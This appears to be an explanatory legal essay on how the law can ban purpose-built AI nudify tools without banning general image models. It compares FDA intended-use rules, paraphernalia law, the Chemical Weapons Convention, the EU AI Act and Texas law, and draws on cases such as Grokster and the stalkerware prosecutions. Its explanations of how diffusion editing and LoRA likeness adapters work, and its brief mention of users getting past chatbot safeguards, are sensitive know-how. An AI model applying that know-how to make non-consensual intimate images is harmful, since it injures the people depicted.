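# How law can prohibit AI systems designed for harm when general models can do the same

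## Why a purpose-built tool and a general model can produce the same harm

A nudify tool is an AI tool that makes a real person appear naked or in a sexual act in an image. Some nudify tools are purpose-built, meaning their makers designed or adapted them mainly to produce such images. But a general-purpose model, which can do many tasks, most of them lawful, can often produce the same image. If the person shown did not agree to it, the result is a non-consensual intimate image whichever software made it. Legislators who want to prohibit purpose-built tools but allow general-purpose models therefore need a test based on something other than the output. The EU and the UK both wrote such tests into law in 2026.

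The purpose-built market is large. *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, lists 181 websites that turn an uploaded photograph of a real person into a sexualised image. The sites together drew about 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. General models also produce much of this material. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) examines 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos collected over 41 days from one board of the anonymous forum 4chan. It traces more than two fifths of the images to Stable Diffusion, a family of general image models, and about two thirds of the videos to Wan, a general video model, though these shares are approximate because the tracing relies on automated detection. About 56% of the items showed people who were not celebrities.

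### How an image model edits a photograph

Many image models in wide use are diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to an image and the model tries to predict what noise went in, over and over, across a huge collection of captioned pictures. Zang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction-based Image Editing*, give the noising step for Stable Diffusion as

z_t = √α_t · z_0 + √(1 − α_t) · ε

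Here z_0 is a compressed version of the image, ε is random noise, and α_t sets how much of the image remains at step t. The model learns to estimate ε from the noisy version and the caption. It can then generate an image by starting from noise and subtracting its estimate a little at a time until the result fits a caption.

Editing a photograph uses the same technology. Typically, the software compresses the photograph, marks the region to change and fills that region with noise. The model then removes the noise, guided by the user's instruction and the untouched pixels around the region, and the software expands the result back to full size. Other editors work from the whole photograph and the instruction, without a marked region, and some newer ones build the picture piece by piece instead of removing noise. *VIBE* (2026), a paper on one such system, says that many practical editors start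 from a general text-to-image model, which developers then adapt to follow editing instructions.

Zang and colleagues list removing an object, replacing one object with another, changing a background and repairing a damaged picture among the basic editing tasks. Undressing someone in a picture is a replacement task, with skin replacing clothing. The procedure is the same as for replacing a jacket with a coat, an edit that online fashion shops have good reason to want. The model has no information about the body under the clothes, so it generates a plausible one based on the bodies in its training data. ISD notes that researchers have found pornography, non-consensual intimate images and even child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in the web-scraped collections used to train general models. A developer can therefore end up with a model that generates nude images of people without intending to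 build one.

Undressing a real photo is only one way to produce this harm. Cui and colleagues identified 15,902 still images, and their classifiers put about 2,400 in the undressing group, where the face and background stay authentic. The other 13,500 or so were wholly generated scenes with a real person's likeness placed in them. A law that covered only the removal of clothing would miss most of these images.

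### Models, systems, fine-tuning and adapters

A model is a file of numbers, called parameters or weights, whose values are set by training. An AI system is the product people use: a model plus an interface, filters and settings. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) separates the two in its map of the technology because one model can sit behind several interfaces. In January 2026, for example, the social network X began requiring a paid subscription for image requests to the chatbot Grok, but free users could still reach the underlying model by other routes.

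The distinction matters for safeguards, the measures that prevent or limit harmful output. Filtering the training data or training the model to refuse certain requests changes the weights. A filter that checks prompts or finished pictures is part of the system around the model, so anyone who obtains the weights can run them without it.

The developer decides whether to release a model's weights. If the model is closed, the developer keeps the weights and users send requests through a website or programming interface, so every request passes through the developer's systems. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, then run and modify them on their own machine. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) point out in *Deepfakes on Demand* that output filters are often ineffective for open models for this reason.

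Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data to change what it does. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a user who wants better pictures of livestock and trains a model further on photographs of cows. Full fine-tuning alters the whole model file and takes a lot of memory. It takes less memory to train an adapter, a small file of extra parameters that the user loads alongside the original model. The usual kind is a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves each large table of weights W unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds nearly 17 million numbers. If B and A are each 16 numbers wide on their thin side, together they hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many.

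That saving put the technique within reach of hobbyists. According to Hawkins and colleagues, as few as 20 photographs, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and about 15 minutes can be enough to make an adapter for one person's likeness. They found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants that reproduce identifiable people, most of them adapters, downloaded almost 15 million times in total. But an adapter works only with the base model, whose maker may never have heard of the person the adapter depicts.

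### Five example systems

Five examples cover most of the range that a legal test has to sort.

- System A is a website sold for undressing people in photographs.
- System B is a general image editor that its provider runs on its own servers, with safeguards that the provider has tested.
- System C is the same editor without the safeguards.
- System D is an open-weight general image model.
- System E is an adapter that makes D produce sexual images of one real person.

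Real counterparts of A are easy to recognise. In *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025) examined 20 undressing websites and found that 19 focused on women in their pictures, text or both. Only half mentioned that the user should have the consent of the person shown. It is harder to establish which models these sites use. ISD describes nudify tools as typically built on open general models such as Stable Diffusion or Flux, which would make A little more than D with a commercial website. Ding and colleagues are more cautious, because the sites do not disclose their models and they know of no study that has traced the connection. ISD's description seems plausible, since D is free and capable, but a particular site's own pages would not be enough to prove it.

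B and C can have the same weights, interface and advertising. ISD found real products like C in articles and forum posts on how to undress people in images. These recommended ordinary photo editors, face-swap tools and clothes changers, which were mainly meant for other purposes but appeared to lack safeguards against this use. B's safeguards can fail too, so "tested safeguards" is best read as a claim about how often an attempt succeeds. Ding and colleagues cite reporting by *WIRED* that users had got ChatGPT and Gemini, both general products from large companies, to strip women in photographs down to bikinis.

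Stable Diffusion and Flux are obvious examples of general models. Purpose-built adapters often reveal their purpose, since uploaders tend to name them after the person depicted and add tags. The tags are an inconsistent guide, however. Among some 34,000 variants labelled "Celebrity" on the model-sharing site Civitai, Hawkins and colleagues found that 14.5% were tagged "sexy" and 0.2% "nude". They suspect that some uploaders disguise the intended use to stay within the site's rules.

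All five can produce the same picture. A and C produce it on request, though C needs a slightly longer request. B produces it when someone gets past its safeguards. D produces it on the user's own computer from a photograph and an instruction, or from the instruction alone when E is loaded.

### Two errors a rule can make

A rule can err by banning a product that should stay legal or by allowing one that should be banned. Each of the simplest candidate rules makes one of these errors badly.

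A law against any system that can produce non-consensual intimate images would ban A, C and E, as intended. It would also ban D, and so stop the architecture, animation, teaching and advertising work that people do with general image models. It might ban B too, because no provider can show that its safeguards will hold against every user, and a rule based on capability makes no allowance for a provider's efforts. EU lawmakers saw this difficulty, and in the recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) they disclaimed any wish to stop providers developing the technical capability.

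Suppose the law bans only systems whose makers declare the harmful purpose. The ban would leave B and D alone, but it would also miss C, whose provider has never mentioned undressing anyone. It would cover A only until its owner rewrote the home page. App store searches give some idea of how this would work. In March 2026, ISD searched the Apple and Google stores for the usual nudify terms and found numerous apps. By June the same searches returned nothing, which is real progress against apps that advertise the function. But ISD warns that keyword checks may miss editing, face-swap and clothes-changing apps that can do the same job under another description, and a seller can switch to such a description by editing a store listing.

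American states have already split along these lines. Ding and colleagues read Tennessee's law as covering tools "designed for the purpose of creating" the prohibited material. They read Arkansas's law as allowing civil suits against the provider or developer of image technology that somebody used to make such material, if the technology lacked reasonable safeguards. They observe that a nudify tool nobody has yet used could fall under the Tennessee law but not the Arkansas one. The reverse seems true of C, which could fall under the Arkansas law but not the Tennessee one once somebody has misused it.

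How much each error matters depends on the system. Wrongly banning D would take a tool away from a great many people who harm nobody. If the law wrongly spares A, a business can keep charging for each abusive image. C is the hard case because its lawful uses are as real as B's, yet its provider could end most of the harm by adding what B already has.

### Five tests

Courts, regulators and legislators have tried five ways to improve on the two crude rules. Under an intended-use test, they judge what the product is for by what its maker says and does. They can also use marketing evidence, inferring a harmful purpose from advertisements, names, tags and instructions. Under a primary-design test, they ask whether the product mainly serves the harmful use or has real and substantial lawful uses. Under a missing-safeguards test, they ask whether the provider left out reasonable measures against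 an output it should have foreseen. In a design-defect claim, an injured person argues that the design itself makes the product unreasonably unsafe.

### Who can be liable, and in what kind of case

A single picture can involve several people. For a picture made with E, a company trained D and released the weights, somebody else adapted D by training the extra file, a model-sharing site hosted that file, and a user typed the prompt. There may also be a seller. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces*, a study of the freelance marketplace Fiverr, documents sellers who train custom sexually explicit models and LoRAs to order. With A, one operator may do everything except supply the photograph. But another business may also be involved, since 5 of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues examined offered their best-paying customers a programming interface through which another business could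 resell the function.

Statutes do not always make clear which of these people they mean. Ding and colleagues found that several American states punish whoever "creates" a fake intimate image without specifying who in the chain counts as the creator. Of the 63 state laws they read, only 5 explicitly target technology companies or developers; the great majority target individuals who make, solicit or share the images. Businesses less directly involved also keep the trade running. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) counts the promoters who advertise nudify products on internet forums among its actors. ISD found that the network company Cloudflare delivered 104 of the 181 sites in ISD's study, with no suggestion that Cloudflare knew what they were.

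The law can reach these people through three kinds of proceeding, which differ in who brings the case and what follows from losing it.

Prosecutors must normally prove a criminal offence beyond reasonable doubt, and conviction can mean prison. The UK offence in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* covers anyone who makes, adapts, supplies or offers to supply an intimate-image generator, with a maximum sentence of three years. Company officers who consent to the offence or connive at it also commit it. A host that stores a user's file is not liable if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly on finding out. A companion provision, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, also covers possession of a tool made for producing CSAM, though the official text marks it as not yet in force.

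Under a regulatory ban, a public authority can order a product off the market or fine the company behind it. The EU prohibition is a ban of this kind, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement gave companies until 2 December 2026 to comply. It binds providers, who develop a system and place it on the market under their own name, and deployers, who use one under their own authority. EU law excludes personal, non-professional activity from the definition of deployer, so a man who uses AI at home to undress a colleague in a photograph can be punished only under national criminal law.

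In a civil claim, the injured person usually sues for compensation or an order to stop. She needs to show only that her account is more likely than not to be true, a lower standard of proof than a prosecutor must meet. Sometimes a public official sues instead, as the Attorney General can in Arkansas. Civil claims, prosecution and regulatory action can run side by side. The European Union's ban left prosecution and national civil remedies in place, subject to the rule against punishing anyone twice for the same conduct. The operator of A could therefore face both a regulator and a lawsuit from the woman in the photograph over the same website.

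## Intended use: how law decides what a product is for

Under an intended-use test, the same object can be lawful when one person sells it and unlawful when another does. A court applying the test has to decide whose purpose counts, what evidence can prove it and how much of that purpose must be harmful. Legislators have answered these questions differently, and their answers determine whether a ban covers only System A, the undressing website, or also the general editors and models that can make the same picture.

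### Objective intent in drug and device law

American medical regulation has the most developed version of the intended-use test. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can treat a substance as a drug, or an object as a medical device, only if somebody intends it for a use such as treating disease or altering the body. The FDA has no authority over industrial silicone, but it does over silicone that a clinic operator injects to enlarge a client's buttocks, and the government has prosecuted an operator for doing this.

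Two nearly identical rules, 21 CFR 201.128 for drugs and 21 CFR 801.4 for devices, govern how officials and courts identify a product's intended use. Both refer to the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labelling, which means a purpose inferred from outward evidence rather than from the maker's private state of mind. The device rule, *Meaning of intended uses*, allows evidence from the firm's expressions, the product's design or composition, and the circumstances of its distribution.

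FDA last amended the rules in 2021 and defended them in the Federal Register (2021), the government's official journal. Its example of design evidence is a stent (a small tube that holds a blood vessel open) that a firm sells for one use but sizes for another. Its example of composition evidence is Pets Smellfree, a pet food additive that contained an antibiotic. The appeals court relied heavily on expert testimony about the antibiotic's effects when it held that the additive was a drug. Such evidence is persuasive because the product fits the real use better than the claimed one. It would be much weaker against a product that fits both uses equally well, such as a general image model.

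A prosecution in Duluth, Minnesota, illustrates the rule. The defendants owned or worked at the Last Place on Earth, a shop that sold synthetic marijuana as incense, potpourri or bath salts. The packets carried the words "not for human consumption", but the defendants knew that customers bought the contents as drugs. The judge told jurors to ask what a reasonable person would conclude the seller intended, given all the relevant information. The jury convicted every defendant of distributing misbranded drugs, meaning drugs without the labelling that the law requires. UK legislators have since included a reasonable-person test in a 2026 offence.

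Two further features of the FDA system matter for AI. A product can have several intended uses, and one that the agency has not authorised is enough to cause legal trouble, even if it accounts for few of the product's sales. Intended use can also change as a product moves down the supply chain. A distributor who sells an article for a new purpose must supply labelling for that purpose, whatever the manufacturer intended. By the same reasoning, someone who turns a general model into an undressing service would be answerable for that purpose, even though the model's developer never intended it.

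### What a seller's knowledge proves

Makers of general image models know that some people misuse them, so it matters whether knowing about a use counts as intending it. Before 2021, FDA rules suggested that it might. The old device rule, quoted in FDA Law Blog's *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends*, gave a manufacturer labelling duties if it merely knew of facts showing that buyers would use the device for something else. This was awkward because doctors may lawfully prescribe an approved product for an unapproved use (off-label use), and manufacturers generally know when they do.

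The 2021 amendment removed that sentence. The agency no longer regards a firm as intending a new use of an authorised device "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that health care providers are using it that way. The drug rule changed in almost the same terms, according to the law firm King & Spalding's comparison, *FDA Finalizes Intended Use Regulations*. This protection covers only products that already have a lawful medical use, and knowledge can still count against a firm when other evidence also suggests that it intended the new use.

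Johnson, who sold a cough-suppressant ingredient called dextromethorphan for recreational use, had no such protection. Five of his customers died during the four months his company operated. The ingredient was not a controlled substance, so prosecutors could not use the ordinary drug laws and relied on its intended use instead. Johnson pleaded guilty to three misbranding charges, and the trial court sentenced him to 77 months in prison. The appeals court stressed that he kept selling after he learned of the first deaths.

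By analogy, the provider of a general photo editor would not intend it to be used for undressing people merely because the provider had read forum posts recommending it for that. The comparison favors the provider, though, because doctors who use a product off-label are licensed professionals acting lawfully, whereas people who undress a colleague in a photograph are committing the abuse that the law wants to prevent.

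The law firm Sidley Austin, in *Four Ways FDA's New Intended Use Regulations* (2021), objected that FDA's amended intended-use rule replaced a standard based mainly on a firm's claims with a "potentially standardless" one based on relevance. FDA had already answered similar complaints when it issued the rule, saying that it had weighed all relevant evidence for decades and that courts had repeatedly approved. Medical companies can consult those decades of decisions, but the provider of an image editor would have almost none to consult, so the same wording would give it much less guidance.

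### "Primarily intended or designed for use"

Congress set a higher threshold for drug equipment. It defined drug paraphernalia as items "primarily intended or designed for use" with illegal drugs, and the Supreme Court interpreted the phrase in *Posters 'N' Things, Ltd. v. United States* (1994). Lana Acty's company ran an Iowa shop that sold pipes, scales and powders for diluting drugs, and it advertised "Coke Kits". Acty argued that "primarily intended" referred to the seller's state of mind, so prosecutors had to prove what she wanted her customers to do.

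The Court rejected that reading and divided the phrase into two tests, neither of which depends on the seller's wishes. An item is "designed for use" with drugs if its physical features leave it no other realistic use. The justices put bongs in this group and dismissed their use as flower vases as contrived. An item is "primarily intended" for drug use if customers in general are likely to use it that way.

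To convict, prosecutors still had to show that the seller knew customers in general were likely to use the goods with drugs, though not that any particular buyer would. The Court did not require a harmful purpose, because a shopkeeper's purpose is to sell things and she may be indifferent to how buyers use them. It upheld the convictions. Acty's nine-year sentence also covered money laundering and aiding the manufacture of cocaine.

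Scales and razor blades are harder to classify because most buyers have innocent uses for them. The majority held that the way a shop displays and sells such items can make them paraphernalia in that shop, even though scales as a class are not. In *United States v. Search of Music City*, a later Tennessee case, a court counted a company's storage of scales in a warehouse with other drug equipment against it. Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by two colleagues, would have gone further and made the seller's intention sufficient. On his view, a druggist who explains how to take cocaine through a drinking straw has sold paraphernalia. The majority answered that a single customer's remark could not turn a box of paper clips into paraphernalia, since the statutory test was based on customers generally.

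The majority's approach works well for a shop like Acty's but poorly for a popular general product. If one customer in twenty used an image editor to undress people in photos, the result could be a vast number of abusive images, yet the editor's likely use would still be ordinary editing. Scalia's approach would cover the editor if its provider wanted that business, whatever the proportion, but it would require proof of what the provider wanted.

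### The general purpose criterion for chemicals

The negotiators of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention faced a similar difficulty. Cities clean drinking water with chlorine, which armies have also used as a poison gas. A list of banned chemicals would harm industry if it included chlorine and leave a gap if it didn't. It would also miss any poison not yet invented.

The negotiators therefore defined the weapon by its purpose, a rule known as the general purpose criterion. Article II of the treaty, in the text NACWC publishes, counts toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". The permitted purposes include industry, medicine, research and protection against chemical attack. The treaty also lists chemicals, and inspectors use these lists, but WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) notes that a chemical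 intended for weapons counts as a chemical weapon whether or not it is listed.

The exception has a second condition, that "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". India's national authority for the treaty, NACWC, explains in *Fundamental Provisions* that this objective condition protects against abuse of the intent condition. A laboratory that keeps a few grams of nerve agent can plausibly say they are for testing gas masks. If it kept several tonnes, inspectors could reject that explanation without proving what anyone intended.

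Only part of this check applies to AI. An investigator could ask whether the type of model suits the claimed purpose. For instance, they could ask why a clothes-changing app for fashion shops needed training on matched pairs of clothed and naked photographs. Quantity is much less informative, because a model file is the same size whether its owner plans to make no abusive pictures, one, or a million.

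### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

Article 3(12) of the 2024 AI Act, the EU's main regulation on AI, defines intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". This includes the context and conditions of use, as specified in the provider's instructions, promotional or sales material and statements, and technical documentation.

This is narrower than the FDA rule in both respects. Only the provider's purpose counts, and the listed evidence is what the provider has written or said. The list does not include customers' actual behaviour. Design matters mainly through technical documents that the provider prepares.

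The narrow definition makes sense because the Act uses it mainly to sort systems into risk classes, often before anyone has used them. Software for ranking job applicants, for example, is generally high-risk because its provider offers it for recruitment. At that stage the provider's own account is the obvious evidence of what a system is for, and most companies have reason to describe their products accurately to customers. Someone selling a product for abuse, however, has reason to misdescribe it. The Act partly addresses this problem through the separate concept of foreseeable misuse, which covers uses outside the intended purpose that a maker should expect from ordinary human behaviour. Article 25, the Act's counterpart to FDA's rule on later sellers, also places the provider's duties on a business that repurposes a system so that it becomes high-risk.

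### "Sole intent" in Texas

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (*H.B. No. 149*), which took effect on 1 January 2026, makes intent part of its prohibitions. Its section on sexual images forbids anyone to "develop or distribute an artificial intelligence system with the sole intent of producing" CSAM or unlawful sexual deepfakes. The ban also applies when the sole intent is to help produce such material or to distribute it.

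The section on constitutional rights likewise applies to a system developed or deployed "with the sole intent" that it infringe, restrict or otherwise impair those rights. Other sections do not require sole intent. The discrimination clause requires only "the intent to unlawfully discriminate", although unequal results alone are not enough to prove that intent. Under another clause, a person may not "intentionally develop or distribute" a system that holds sexual text conversations while imitating a child. A company that deliberately added such a character to a general chatbot could therefore break the law, while a company that added an undressing feature to a general image editor would have a defence under the sole-intent clause.

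Prosecutors might avoid the "sole" requirement by using another section, which prohibits developing or deploying AI "in a manner that intentionally aims to incite or encourage" self-harm, harm to another person or criminal activity. Making a sexual deepfake of someone without consent is a crime in Texas, so a website that urges visitors to digitally undress a classmate arguably encourages crime, even if the site has other uses. That argument would not work against an image editor whose provider never mentions undressing.

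Only the state attorney general can sue under the Act, and only after giving the accused 60 days' notice. The attorney general cannot sue if the accused fixes the problem in that time and documents the fix. Penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the court considers curable and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one it considers incurable, with up to $40,000 a day for a continuing violation. A defendant is not liable for another person's prohibited use of its system, which gives makers of general models considerable protection.

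*Texas AI Law at 6 Months* (Driscoll, 2026) reported that nobody had been sued under the Act by 5 June 2026. The Act may still have had an effect, because a successful warning would not lead to a lawsuit. But the attorney general, Ken Paxton, has preferred other laws. When Texas sued OpenAI in October 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT, its two counts were under the state's deceptive trade practices law and a children's online safety law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026). Driscoll notes that the deceptive practices law requires less proof than an intent standard does.

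Klibanoff (2026) reported that month in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that Texas had also taken no action against Elon Musk over sexual deepfakes made with Grok, his AI company's chatbot. Musk was helping to fund Paxton's Senate campaign, so the inaction may reveal little about the legal merits. Nathan Johnson, a Democrat, won the November election for attorney general (Law360, *Democrat Nathan Johnson Wins Race For Texas AG*), so enforcement could change.

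### Disclaimers, second purposes and silence

A maker can try to escape an intended-use test by denying the harmful purpose, adding a harmless one, or saying nothing. How well each tactic works depends on what evidence the law admits and how much of the product's purpose must be harmful.

Disclaimers have given sellers little protection under the FDA rules. One seller, Dessart, offered the active ingredients of Viagra and similar medicines on a website that described them as "for research only", and a jury convicted him on all 23 counts. In a case about cocaine substitutes sold as incense, the appeals court wrote that "self-serving labels cannot be allowed to mask the vendor's true intent". Some undressing sites carry a similar disclaimer, a reminder to get consent. A jury free to consider all the evidence could ask whether a site ever checked for consent.

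Rewriting a website doesn't necessarily help either. In one letter to an importer, FDA relied partly on a pattern of edits that deleted references to how much of a psychoactive ingredient the product contained. Archived copies of System A's old home page could likewise count against its operator. The same edits would help more under the EU definition, because the provider's current materials are the main evidence of what the system is for.

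A second purpose helps a defendant most where the law requires a sole intent. The operator of A could add a swimwear try-on feature, or say that the site exists for adults who want to undress photographs of themselves. A Texas court might dismiss either as contrived, as the Supreme Court did with the flower vase. But if even a modest number of customers used the try-on feature, sole intent would be hard to prove on any ordinary reading of "sole". A defendant could even cite the Supreme Court's remark about shopkeepers and argue that his only intent was to make money. Judges would probably resist an argument that made the clause meaningless, but legislators could have avoided it by writing "primary" or "a purpose".

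Staying silent about a product's intended use may not protect the seller. In *United States v. Travia*, the defendants were accused of selling balloons of laughing gas in the car park of a rock concert, without labels or advertisements. The court observed that buyers and sellers in that setting needed no label to understand what was being sold and why, and that the lack of one might even strengthen the case against the defendants. This argument depends on the setting, though, and an ordinary app store offers no comparable evidence of what a general photo editor is meant for.

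### The five example systems

Suppose a ban on tools for making non-consensual intimate images used each of these standards in turn. The results would probably be as follows.

| System | FDA standard: one harmful purpose, all evidence | Paraphernalia standard: likely use by customers generally | EU definition: provider's own materials | Texas standard: sole intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: undressing website | Banned | Banned | Banned while its materials offer undressing | Banned, unless a second purpose is credible |
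| B: general editor with safeguards | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| C: same editor without safeguards | Uncertain | Allowed, unless undressing is the usual use | Allowed | Allowed |
| D: open-weight general model | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| E: adapter for sexual images of one person | Banned | Banned | Depends on the uploader's description | Probably banned, if an adapter counts as a "system" |

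The test works best for separating A from D. Even if A runs on D's unmodified weights, each has its own supplier, and one supplier's purpose does not automatically pass to the other. A rule based on capability could not make that distinction. E is also fairly easy to classify under any standard that considers design, because a file trained to produce sexual images of one real person has few other plausible uses. Its uploader could still claim that the person consented, so investigators would need to identify the person and ask.

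C is still difficult to classify because its provider says nothing about undressing and most of its customers edit holiday photographs. FDA's approach to software offers a partial analogy. The agency may leave out of its review a function that a medical device's maker has locked, but the maker must obtain any necessary clearance before unlocking it. By the same reasoning, B's safeguards are evidence that undressing is not part of its purpose. C's lack of a lock is weaker evidence that undressing is part of its purpose, since the provider may have been careless or short of money. To prove a harmful purpose, an investigator would need evidence that the provider steered C towards undressing, such as training data that paired clothed and naked photographs, or a staff message proposing to keep the filter off because forum users were buying subscriptions.

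## Marketing as evidence of a harmful purpose

A provider that wants customers for an abusive use has to reach them, which usually leaves a record. Investigators can read the advertisements, check which search terms led to the website and see where the provider sold the product. They can also ask what support staff told customers and what the provider charged for. In the United States, several sellers have lost cases because of this kind of evidence, even though their products also had lawful uses.

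### The Grokster case

The leading decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd.* (2005). Two companies, Grokster and StreamCast, gave away software that let people copy files directly from one another's computers. It worked with any kind of file, and some people used it to share Shakespeare or to release their own music. But a statistician working for the film and music companies found that nearly 90% of the files available on one network were copyrighted works. Grokster and StreamCast conceded that most downloads were infringing.

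The lower courts had ruled for the two companies, relying on *Sony*, an earlier case about video recorders, which protects sellers of products with substantial lawful uses. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the lower courts had read *Sony* too broadly. Under *Sony*, courts may not presume a bad purpose merely because a company sells a product that some customers misuse, but they may still consider direct evidence of that purpose. Under the rule lawyers call inducement, a company that distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for its users' infringements, whatever lawful uses the product has.

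The justices singled out three kinds of evidence:

- Both companies pursued a known source of demand for infringement, the former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that copyright holders had sued.
- Neither company tried to develop filters or any other means of reducing infringement.
- Both companies sold advertising that appeared while people used the software, so their income rose with use, and most of the use was infringing.

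The Court relied mostly on evidence that the companies sought Napster's users. Grokster put codes in its website so that people who searched for "Napster" or "free filesharing" would find Grokster instead. A StreamCast executive wrote that the company would be ready to capture "the flood of their 32 million users" if a court closed Napster down. StreamCast also drafted advertisements that asked Napster's customers what they would do then. Nobody established that StreamCast ran the advertisements, but the Court still treated the drafts as evidence of what the company wanted.

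Missing filters could not have decided the case alone. In a footnote, the Court said that a company is not liable merely for failing to prevent infringement if its product has substantial lawful uses. Otherwise every maker of a general product would in effect have to build filters, and little of Sony's protection would remain. Advertising income also proves little alone, since most lawful businesses earn more when people use their products more. Both facts mattered in Grokster because other evidence already pointed to a harmful purpose. Lack of money might explain a missing filter, but it would not explain why StreamCast also refused another company's offer to help monitor infringement and blocked the internet addresses of organisations that it suspected of monitoring.

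The Court took a similar view of customer support. Neither ordinary technical help nor knowing that some customers infringe makes a company liable. But the justices counted it against both companies that they had helped users who asked how to find and play copyrighted material. The Court sent the case back to the trial court, which held that StreamCast had induced infringement, according to Seltzer's *Peer-to-Peer and Indirect Liability*.

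To prove inducement in copyright law, a claimant must show that somebody used the product to infringe. A ban on nudify tools need not have an equivalent requirement. A legislature that wants to stop a tool before it has any victims has to make it an offence to supply or advertise the tool, whether or not anyone has used it.

### Spyware and the advertising offence

In 1968, Congress made it a crime to make, possess, sell or advertise a device while knowing, or having reason to know, that its design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. The same law, section 2512 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, makes it a crime to advertise any other device for that use. A shop may therefore sell an ordinary voice recorder, but it may not advertise it as a way to bug a husband's car. Both crimes carry a maximum sentence of five years in prison.

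Prosecutors used both parts of the section against Hammad Akbar in 2014. The Justice Department's *Pakistani Man Indicted for Selling 'StealthGenie' Spyware App* described the prosecution as the first criminal case over the advertising and sale of phone spyware. Akbar's app, StealthGenie, recorded calls, copied messages and let the buyer listen to conversations near the phone. A buyer could install it with only a few minutes' access to the victim's phone. According to the indictment, the business plan listed people who suspected a partner of cheating as the target customers. The website focused on buyers who did not own the phone they wanted to monitor, and prosecutors alleged that Akbar and others had made up its customer testimonials.

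Akbar faced four charges: conspiracy, selling an interception device, advertising a known interception device, and advertising a device as one for secret interception. He pleaded guilty to the second and third, according to the official announcement reposted in PogoWasRight's *Man Pleads Guilty for Selling StealthGenie Spyware App*. The court fined him $500,000, as SecurityWeek's *Man Pleads Guilty to Selling StealthGenie Spyware* reported, and he did not go to prison. His plea left out the fourth charge, which depended on advertising alone, so the case did not test whether a seller could be convicted for how he advertised a product with an innocent design.

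The next conviction of a stalkerware seller came more than eleven years later. Stalkerware is spyware sold for watching a partner or another private person. Bryan Fleming, who ran pcTattletale from Michigan, pleaded guilty in January 2026. The Record's *Stalkerware operator pleads guilty in rare prosecution* describes the evidence against him. Fleming had appeared in a YouTube video recommending the software to people who doubted a spouse's honesty. When an undercover agent posed as an affiliate, who would promote the software for a commission, Fleming sent him four banners, including one that advertised the "#1 catch a cheater spy app". The agent then posed as a woman who wanted to monitor her boyfriend's phone, and Fleming offered to help with the installation. When a real customer worried that pcTattletale's name would show up on a boyfriend's credit card receipt, Fleming replied that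 the purchase could appear as a "generic computer scan". His website cautioned customers against unlawful use, but the rest of the evidence made that warning hard to take seriously.

The sentence was light. CyberScoop's *pcTattleTale stalkerware maker sentence includes fine, supervised release* reports that a judge gave Fleming supervised release and a $5,000 fine. The fine equals the price of about 50 subscriptions at the $99.99 the undercover agent paid. Investigators had begun looking at pcTattletale and more than 100 other websites in June 2021. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told The Record that only a handful of stalkerware companies had faced any consequences. She expected the conviction to deter American sellers, but many sellers operate abroad. Marketing evidence made this case easy to prove, but it does not ensure that prosecutors will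 bring similar cases.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has used civil cases instead. In 2019 it accused Retina-X Studios, which sold three phone-monitoring apps, of failing to ensure that customers used them lawfully. Under the settlement, Retina-X could sell such apps only to buyers who stated a lawful purpose, such as monitoring their own child, and the apps had to show an icon on the phone. The FTC thus treated monitoring software as a product that safeguards could make acceptable. In 2021 it went further and banned the company behind SpyFone, another hidden monitoring app, and its chief executive from the surveillance business.

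### NanoCore and the choice of sales channel

Taylor Huddleston's NanoCore was closer to a general product. It let one person control another person's computer remotely, as company IT departments often need to do. Huddleston said he wrote it as a cheap option for small businesses and public agencies, and Techdirt's *FBI Arrests Creator Of Remote Access Tool* argued that his conduct supported this account. He had publicly told users that "NanoCore does not permit illegal use" and that the program was not malware.

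However, he announced, sold and supported it on HackForums, a large website for people interested in hacking. Prosecutors charged him with conspiracy and with aiding and abetting computer intrusions. Their indictment mentioned the forum eight times, according to The Daily Beast's *FBI Arrests Hacker Who Hacked No One*. The law professor James Grimmelmann told the outlet that a seller of dual-use technology does not usually face criminal liability without "a pretty clear intent to promote the criminal use". Krebs on Security (2017) reported that prosecutors were also citing logs of group chats as proof of that intent.

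Huddleston pleaded guilty in July 2017, admitting that he had intended his products for malicious use. The court sentenced him to 33 months in prison and two years of supervised release, according to the Justice Department's *Arkansas Man Sentenced to Prison for Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware* (2018). That announcement put the number of computers users had infected or tried to infect in the tens of thousands, while the local prosecutors' version, the Justice Department's *Man Sentenced for Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware* (2018), put it at more than 100,000.

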